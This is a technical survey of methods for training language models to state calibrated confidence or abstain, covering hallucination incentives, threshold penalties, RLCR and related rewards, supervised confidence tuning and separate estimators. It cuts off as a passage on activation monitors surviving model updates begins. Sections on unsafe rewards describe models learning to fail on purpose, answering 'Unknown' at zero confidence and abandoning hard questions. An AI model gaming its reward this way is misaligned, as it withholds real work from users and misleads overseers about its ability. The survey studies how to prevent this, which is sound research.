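Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no points for a blank. If a model's best answer has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

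Most tests that developers use to compare their models give no credit for "I don't know". This was true of nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most, and under its grading guide, an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

Better knowledge would reduce the need to guess but could not remove it, because some facts, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities broadly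 match the frequencies in that text, as pretraining encourages. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that a model can still avoid such errors after pretraining by declining to answer.

Right-or-wrong grading also discourages developers from adopting methods that reduce errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model generated two answers to each of 4,326 short factual questions, and gave an answer only if it judged the two consistent. The safeguard reduced wrong answers for all four models. But it also reduced right answers, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

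### A penalty that sets a threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, state it in the question and set the penalty for errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

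This is positive when $p$ is above $t$ and negative when it is below, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when $p$ is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, an error loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.) An answer with a probability of 0.7 then has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. At a probability of 0.8, the expected value is +0.2, so the model should answer.

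Exams have long penalized wrong answers. The American SAT once did, and several Indian entrance exams do or used to. Stating the penalty in the question lets a single model guess freely in a quiz and hold back where errors have serious consequences. Without that information, the model has to be equally cautious in every situation.

Telling current models about the penalty helps, but not enough. When Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule for $t = 0.5$ to each question, which deducts as many points for an error as it awards for a right answer, all four models scored better than without it. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The safeguard that looked harmful when judged by accuracy alone improved every model's score at every penalty.

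Those models were only given the rule in a prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it as a training reward for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Each training problem came with a random threshold between 0 and 1 and the matching penalty. The training failed, and the model declined to answer about equally often at every threshold. It declined too often even at 0, where it should always have guessed. Wu and colleagues think the constantly changing thresholds made the reward too noisy to learn from.

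### One reward for every threshold

They then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model state a confidence $q$ with every answer. For any threshold $t$, the system can give the answer if $q$ is at least $t$ and decline otherwise. The stated confidence determines whether the system answers or declines at each threshold, so the reward can be the average result over all thresholds.

To keep the largest penalties finite, Wu and colleagues rescaled the points for each threshold to +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for declining. This leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. With $y$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit in one line:

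$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The RLCR reward, proposed by Damani and colleagues, is the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that correctness. A right answer given with high confidence receives close to 1, and a wrong answer given with high confidence receives close to −1. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives 0.

Taking the average over the chance $p$ that the answer is right gives

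$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

An honest report, $q = p$, removes the second term and earns $p^2$. With $p = 0.7$, stating 0.7 earns 0.49, while stating 0.95 earns 0.49 − 0.0625, or about 0.43. The reward also favors better answers, because $p^2$ rises with $p$. An honestly reported answer with a 0.8 chance of being right earns 0.64.

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any answer, stating honest confidence earns the highest average reward, and that among answers given with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce this behaviour, or that the model will have good discrimination. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones earns the most reward by stating its overall success rate every time.

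### When a wrong answer pays better

A model can always reduce the calibration penalty to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Under RLCR, this gets a reward of 0, which is less than the expected reward of $p^2$ for an honest attempt. But a small change to the reward can make the deliberately wrong answer score higher than the honest attempt.

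Suppose a builder triples the Brier penalty to improve calibration. An honest attempt now earns $p - 3p(1-p)$ on average. With $p = 0.3$ that is 0.3 − 0.63 = −0.33, while a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 still earns 0, so the model gets more reward by failing on purpose. If the penalty has weight $k$, this happens whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. That threshold is two thirds for a weight of 3 and one half for a weight of 2. At a weight of 1 or less, failing on purpose never earns more than an honest attempt.

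The logarithmic score has the same fault at any weight. It is a proper scoring rule with a penalty of $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. As $q$ approaches 0, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh it. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which the model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown odds and had to predict the next draw, but could also give an invalid answer. Under the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, with a confidence of 0. This made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy, while the model trained with RLCR correctly predicted 34% of the draws.

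Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe. They let the reward be any smooth function $f(c)$ of the stated confidence $c$ for right answers, and any other smooth function $g(c)$ for wrong ones. Deliberate error never pays, and honesty is never worse than misreporting, under these conditions:

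- At every confidence level, $c\,f'(c) + (1-c)\,g'(c) = 0$. If the true chance is $c$, the gain from stating slightly more when right then exactly balances the loss when wrong.
- As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong one never rises.
- At confidences near 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition excludes the tripled penalty, under which a right answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1 − 3 = −2 and a wrong one earns 0. It is enough to check the reward near 0, because an honest model's expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f - g$, which cannot shrink as confidence rises. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward meeting the conditions is a weighted mixture of threshold penalties, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. A builder can therefore design a safe reward by deciding which thresholds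 matter most.

Correctness-only training also meets these conditions, but only in the weak sense that honesty doesn't reduce the reward. For honesty to be strictly better, $f$ must be strictly increasing and $g$ strictly decreasing over the whole range.

### What bad rewards did in practice

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with various rewards on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. In the modified version, some questions lack one or both of the paragraphs they need. The table gives accuracy on that version.

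| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the number of questions the model got right by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This would be expected if the model gave up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right. By the end of training, some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

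The damage varied greatly between datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy from 39–53%, depending on difficulty, to almost zero. On Big-Math, another mathematics dataset, accuracy hardly changed. Damani and colleagues also found only a small loss with the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% instead of 62.1%. Testing an unsafe reward on one dataset may therefore fail to reveal the problem. Tracking accuracy by difficulty is also useful, because overall accuracy can rise during training while the model stops trying to answer the hardest questions.

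A safe reward does not guarantee good results either. Training with one reward that met all the conditions still reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. A reward with the logarithmic penalty would be safe if the confidence scores were limited to between 1/203 and 202/203 and the penalty were scaled down to match. Tan and colleagues trained with the scaled-down penalty and saw no sign of deliberate errors.

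### How the shape of a reward tilts confidence

All strictly proper rewards are maximized in expectation by the same confidence report, but they differ in how much they penalize deviations from it. A model never learns to report perfectly, so the penalties for small errors can affect the confidence scores it learns to give.

Under RLCR, stating a confidence 0.2 too high or too low lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by about 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by about 0.05. A model that is unsure of its chances is therefore safer understating its confidence. Other rewards in their study penalize overstatement less than understatement. Correctness-only training, which penalizes neither, lies at the overconfident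 end of the range.

In line with this order, rewards nearer the cautious end generally produced less overconfidence in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. On Big-Math, Qwen2.5-3B was well calibrated after training with either RLCR or the cautious reward. A builder could choose the cautious reward where overconfidence is worse than underconfidence, but this is the same safe reward that greatly reduced accuracy on DeepMath.

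### The RLCR experiments

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the pretrained model. For each question, the model wrote 32 responses, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Each response contained the reasoning, the answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model also received a reward for keeping to this format, with the same weight as the calibration reward.

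One experiment used 20,000 HotpotQA questions for training, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included one, and a third included neither, so uncertainty was often justified. The main test used 1,000 new questions with both needed paragraphs. Six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, tested how well the confidence scores carried over to unfamiliar questions.

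The researchers compared RLCR with the pretrained model and with a model trained only for correctness. They got confidence scores for the correctness-trained model in several ways: asking it for a number, averaging the token probabilities of its answer, training a probe on its final layer, and training a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether an answer was right. They trained one classifier with cross-entropy, a logarithmic loss, and another with the Brier score. The table shows the cross-entropy version.

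| Trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness only, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
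| Correctness only, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After correctness-only training, the model almost always stated a confidence close to 1, so its ECE of 0.37 is its error rate. Its AUROC of 0.50 is chance level. RLCR lowered the ECE to 0.03 while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. The confidence scores after RLCR spread over the whole range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8.

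Most of the improvement on HotpotQA is nevertheless in calibration. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0.62 would score 0.235, so only about 0.025 of that drop comes from separating right answers from wrong ones. The plain token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's, and recalibration might have fixed their poor ECE. On the unfamiliar datasets, though, their AUROC was lower than RLCR's, at 0.60 against 0.68.

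These results support using RLCR scores on questions like those in training, for example to decide when to hedge, but not taking the scores at face value on other questions. The ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is less than half of what it was after correctness-only training, but it is still too large for an assistant that answers without hedging when its score is 0.9. A later section covers why scores become less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

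### Mathematics and the case for a separate classifier

In the second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error. They tested the models on three sets of mathematics problems and five other datasets.

| Trained on Big-Math | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
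|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| RLCR after worked examples | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Here the classifier was clearly better than plain RLCR at picking out wrong answers to mathematics problems, with the same ECE, but it was worse on unfamiliar questions. The classifier also requires training and running a second large model, while RLCR produces the score in the same response as the answer.

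RLCR matched the classifier only after an extra step. The model's analyses of its own mathematics had been generic and rarely mentioned particular steps. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write analyses of 500 solutions, and trained the model to imitate those analyses before starting RLCR. This raised the AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy back to 49.8% but made calibration somewhat worse.

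### What the reward contributed

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model analyse its doubts in its response. Damani and colleagues tested the two changes separately on HotpotQA. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its doubts lowered its ECE just from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the reward, and an assistant that has to respond quickly can keep much of it while skipping the analysis.

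Other rewards did less well in the same setting. Further training the correctness-only model on the Brier penalty alone led to empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Applying that penalty only to the analysis and the confidence preserved accuracy and gave an ECE of 0.08, but an AUROC of only 0.53. Another reward gave 0.5 for declining to answer. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.31 when later asked for a numerical confidence, probably because this reward trains the model only to judge whether its confidence is above or below one half.

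The benefit of RLCR also varies with the model. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 after correctness-only training to 0.09 with RLCR. For the newer Qwen3-8B, it fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. AUROC was 0.58 for both, so their confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar datasets, Qwen3-8B did better, with an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.71.

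Trained scores can also be inconsistent with each other. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's confidences added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on unfamiliar datasets. Even so, when the researchers sampled several answers, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote.

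### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RLCR rewards confidence in a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is faulty. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state a second confidence score, for its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward deducts points for any gap between the two scores. When the answer is wrong, the reward deducts points for high confidence in the reasoning, in addition to the usual Brier penalty.

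They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on Big-Math and tested them on mathematics problems, including recent competition problems, and on six unfamiliar datasets.

| Model and method | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
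| Qwen2.5-7B, separate estimator | 56.9% | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, separate estimator | 66.6% | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

RL-ARC improved ECE in every comparison with RLCR, but its effect on AUROC was small for Qwen2.5-7B. The separate estimator, a model trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers, distinguished correct from incorrect answers well on mathematics and poorly elsewhere, as it did in the experiments by Damani and colleagues.

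RLCR reduced accuracy much more in a further test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Accuracy on mathematics was 59.5% with correctness-only training, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC. The small accuracy losses that Damani and colleagues report may therefore not hold for every model.

RL-ARC's formula implies that its extra deductions favour underconfidence. A model can reduce them by stating a lower confidence in its reasoning, but it then has to lower its confidence in the answer to keep the gap between the two small. If both deductions have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.58. Part of the improvement in ECE could therefore come from lowering the stated confidence of models that are otherwise overconfident. The same effect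 would be harmful for a model that is already underconfident.

### Several claims or several answers

An assistant's response often contains several claims, and a single score doesn't show which ones are doubtful. Checking every claim in the training data would take a lot of work, so Wu and colleagues trained a model to state a confidence for each step of a solution while rewarding it based only on the final answer. This required combining the step scores into one.

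Multiplying the step scores gives an overall score of about 0.11 for ten steps at 0.8. That may be right for a wrong solution, but every step still looks fairly safe. If the overall score is instead the lowest step score, the model must give some step 0.11 to reach the same overall score, so it learns to mark the weakest step. On difficult mathematics problems, with GPT-5 judging each step, the lowest-score method had an AUROC of 0.79 for individual steps, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 for the untrained model.

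Sometimes several possible answers help a user more than one answer with a low confidence score. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list several answers with a probability for each. In one example, a patient is feverish, underweight and coughing blood, and the model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. The reward is the number of right answers in the list minus the average squared error of their probabilities. If only one answer can be right, the probabilities must not add up to more than 1.

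Puri and colleagues compared this with sampling three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. On a set of medical cases, the average number of correct diagnoses per list rose from 0.65 to 0.77, and the model used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. It also listed three different diagnoses every time, while the separate samples often repeated each other. But its first diagnosis was correct in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. On programming tasks there was no such trade-off, and the accuracy of the first answer rose from 27% to 48%. The researchers also report better calibration for the lists as a whole. The method therefore suits an assistant that shows alternatives, but can be a poor choice for one that shows only the top answer.

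### Small trained models and large prompted ones

The training experiments described here used models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. As an indirect comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the RLCR reward and compared it with much larger models, which they simply asked for a confidence score.

They also tried using the predictions of a critic, a second network that some forms of reinforcement learning already train to predict the reward a response will earn. With a right-or-wrong reward, this prediction estimates the chance of being right. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and SimpleQA, the factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used. The ECE here is a smoothed version that doesn't depend on how one groups the answers.

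| Model | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, facts | ECE, facts | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLCR reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 54.4% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
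| GPT-5, prompted | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On mathematics, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, although it solved far fewer problems. This may be partly because many of the problems were far too hard for it and easy to recognize as such. The critic was the best calibrated on these problems, but lost most of this advantage on factual questions.

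Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill a model can learn separately from knowledge and carry over to new subjects. The results on factual questions support this only in part. Training on mathematics improved discrimination on those questions from 0.56 to 0.70, but an ECE of 0.46 with 5.8% of answers right suggests that the model's stated confidence averaged about 50%. An assistant using those scores would tell users that its answers had about an even chance of being right, when almost all of them were wrong. GPT-5, with no special training in these experiments, had an ECE of 0.10 on the same questions, so a builder who can use a strong model should measure how well calibrated that model's stated confidence is before training a small one.

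## Training on labelled confidence, separate estimators and later correction

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model generates new responses at every training step. A developer can instead collect answers once, grade them, and use the grades to fine-tune the model's stated confidence, train a separate estimator, or correct the scores the model already gives.

### Targets from repeated samples

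Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses. To teach confidence, developers use examples that each contain an answer followed by a score. A grader can check whether one answer is right, but not how likely the model was to get it right, so developers estimate that probability by sampling several answers to the same question. If seven of ten are right, the target score is 0.7.

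Cacioli tried training Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence, using 2,000 trivia questions. The target confidence for each question ranged from 5% if none of the model's ten answers was right to 95% if all ten were. The preregistered plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that it would not learn to repeat errors. This filter removed 893 questions, including all 729 that the model had never answered correctly. Almost all the remaining targets were close to 95%, and the model learned to state 95% for every question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The preregistered rules required Cacioli to stop after these results.

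In an unplanned step, Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on 1,000 new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same answers, but with the scores shuffled among the questions, reached only 0.501. Both models had practised the format, so the gain came from matching scores to questions.

The rescued model stated either 5% or 95% for 992 of the 1,000 questions. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers at 5% were right 22% of the time. The scores usefully separate the answers into two groups, but if an assistant took the 95% literally and stated those answers without a hedge, almost a quarter of them would be wrong. Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points, as much as it had without the filter, so the wrong answers in the training data were probably not the cause.

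The rescue shows fairly convincingly that confidence training needs examples of low confidence. It is weak evidence that the method works in general, because it was one training run on one small model and Cacioli chose the change after seeing the first result. On a multiple-choice exam not used in training, accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but the grading software could read only 66 of the control model's 498 answers, so a change in answer format may explain much of the increase. The probe on the original model (AUROC 0.805) also did slightly better on trivia and left the answers unchanged.

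### Training without a target

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid estimating a target. The model answers each question once, and a grader marks the answer as right or wrong. Just before the model writes its confidence, the software reads the probability $w_i$ that it gives to each whole number $i$ from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier penalty over these numbers:

$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

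Suppose the answer is wrong and the model states 90% confidence with probability 0.6 and 50% confidence with probability 0.4. The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Putting all the probability on 50% would lower it to 0.25.

Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.667, the model does best by always stating 67. The proof uses the earlier result that the expected Brier penalty for a number is its squared distance from the true chance plus a constant. The expected loss is a weighted average of these penalties, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest one.

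Ordinary fine-tuning on a target of 70 treats 69 and 5 as equally wrong, whereas this loss takes their distance from the target into account. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument for this kind of training. When the right labels are known, training directly on a proper scoring rule has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a reward based on that rule, but without the sampling noise.

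ConfTuner needed only 2,000 HotpotQA questions and four minutes of training on four graphics processors. The table shows the results before and after training. The results for unfamiliar questions are averages across four other datasets.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
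| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Every figure improved, but Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it had trained on. Accuracy usually fell slightly. It fell most for Ministral, from 68% to 62%, on StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps of reasoning.

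Calibration also depended on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its ECE was 0.08 on such problems and 0.23 on HotpotQA. After training on HotpotQA, the figures were 0.13 and 0.04 respectively. A builder should therefore train on questions like those the assistant's users ask.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

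Supervised training can also come before reinforcement learning. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined the confidence scores that three small reasoning models stated on mathematics problems before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a score below 0.5, and scores were high for wrong answers too. The researchers call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

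A narrow prior is a problem because reinforcement learning can reward only the scores that a model outputs. Wang and colleagues prove that how often a model states a score limits the training signal for that score. If a model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses, training can barely raise the probability of 0.4, even where 0.4 would be right. The same limit applies to ConfTuner because its loss averages over the same probabilities, but ConfTuner computes that average exactly, so it can train on a rare score without sampling it.

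After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's confidence scores still clustered in a narrow range. The model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

CalibSFT adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model writes 50 solutions to each problem. Each solution's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the problem and the solution's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right solutions get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which still matches the success rate, but the model must also distinguish its right solutions from its wrong ones.

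CalibSFT also addresses both issues in Cacioli's study. The model solved most problems either always or never, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore drew the same number of examples for every target value. They did not need to filter out wrong solutions, because the model learned only the confidence score from them, not the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues compared this mixed target with four others, using each to fine-tune Qwen3-8B without reinforcement learning. On mathematics, the mixed target gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for token probabilities, 0.73 for the success rate alone and 0.71 for grades from another language model. Agreement in meaning among samples gave 0.58, though that version used only correct solutions.

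The next table shows what each stage contributed. The training problems were all mathematical, and the unfamiliar questions cover trivia, reading and general reasoning.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
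| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT alone is not a substitute for reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar questions, it lowered the ECE but made discrimination worse than in the untrained model. On GSM8K, where the model gets about 94% of the problems right, it raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.31. A likely reason is that training on equally many examples for every target taught the model to give low scores more often than is justified for such easy problems. RLCR training afterwards brought the ECE back down to 0.03.

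The two stages together gave the best scores, but the ECE of 0.18 on unfamiliar questions is still high. Wang and colleagues also looked for a confidence threshold above which they could guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 20% of the answers were wrong. On unfamiliar questions, no such threshold existed for any of the five reward methods they tested. When they trained with CalibSFT first, one existed for each method, but only 17–23% of the answers passed it, compared with 54.5% for a perfect ranking.

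The benefit was larger when the researchers used confidence to decide which questions to send to a stronger model. Qwen3-8B kept its answer if its confidence reached a threshold, and otherwise Qwen3.7-Flash answered. The researchers chose the threshold on half of 4,828 mathematics questions and tested it on the other half. In choosing it, they allowed accuracy to be at most 2 points lower than if the stronger model had answered every question. After Qwen3-8B was trained with DCPO, a reward method similar to RLCR, the system sent 82.9% of the questions to the stronger model. With CalibSFT before DCPO, it sent 33.3%, and accuracy stayed at about 83%.

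This was the largest improvement among the four methods in the routing test. For RLCR, the share fell only from 45.9% to 39.2%. DCPO alone also sent on 82.9% of questions when the allowed loss was 1 point, probably because so many answers had the same score that any lower threshold would have let too many errors through at once.

Most of CalibSFT's compute goes to sampling. Generating 50 solutions per problem took about 147 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), compared with 9 for the fine-tuning and 127 for RLCR. Generating ten per problem took 32. Developers can reuse the samples for several training methods if those methods all start from the same model.

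### A second model as the judge

Fine-tuning a model to give confidence scores can also change its answers, as the accuracy losses above show. A separate estimator avoids this because it leaves the answering model unchanged. The estimator can be a probe on that model's activations, or a second language model that reads the question and answer and predicts whether the answer is right.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that a model is the best judge of its own answers. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer exam questions correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. When the two models could also read the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Xiao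 and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

A builder can therefore choose an estimator based on its knowledge and cost, and can use one estimator for several models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, with the name of the model in each prompt. On Gemma 3 27B's answers to exam questions, this shared estimator had an AUROC of 0.865 and an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.811 and 0.037 for an estimator trained only on Gemma's answers. The shared estimator also worked for Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight. It worked less well on new datasets, but recalibrating it on 5% of a new dataset, roughly 700 graded answers, brought its ECE to the same level as that of an estimator trained on that dataset.

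This approach also works for closed models. Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, trained with ConfTuner, to score answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The average ECE over five datasets was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, but average AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.63. A small estimator may do worse with today's strongest models, because it will often fail to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

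### Keeping the estimator in step

When developers update the answering model, its activations change, and a probe trained before the update may no longer read them correctly. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this with probes that detect harmful requests, personal data and other safety concerns. Duan trained the probes on two models, froze the probes, then updated the models in twelve ways.

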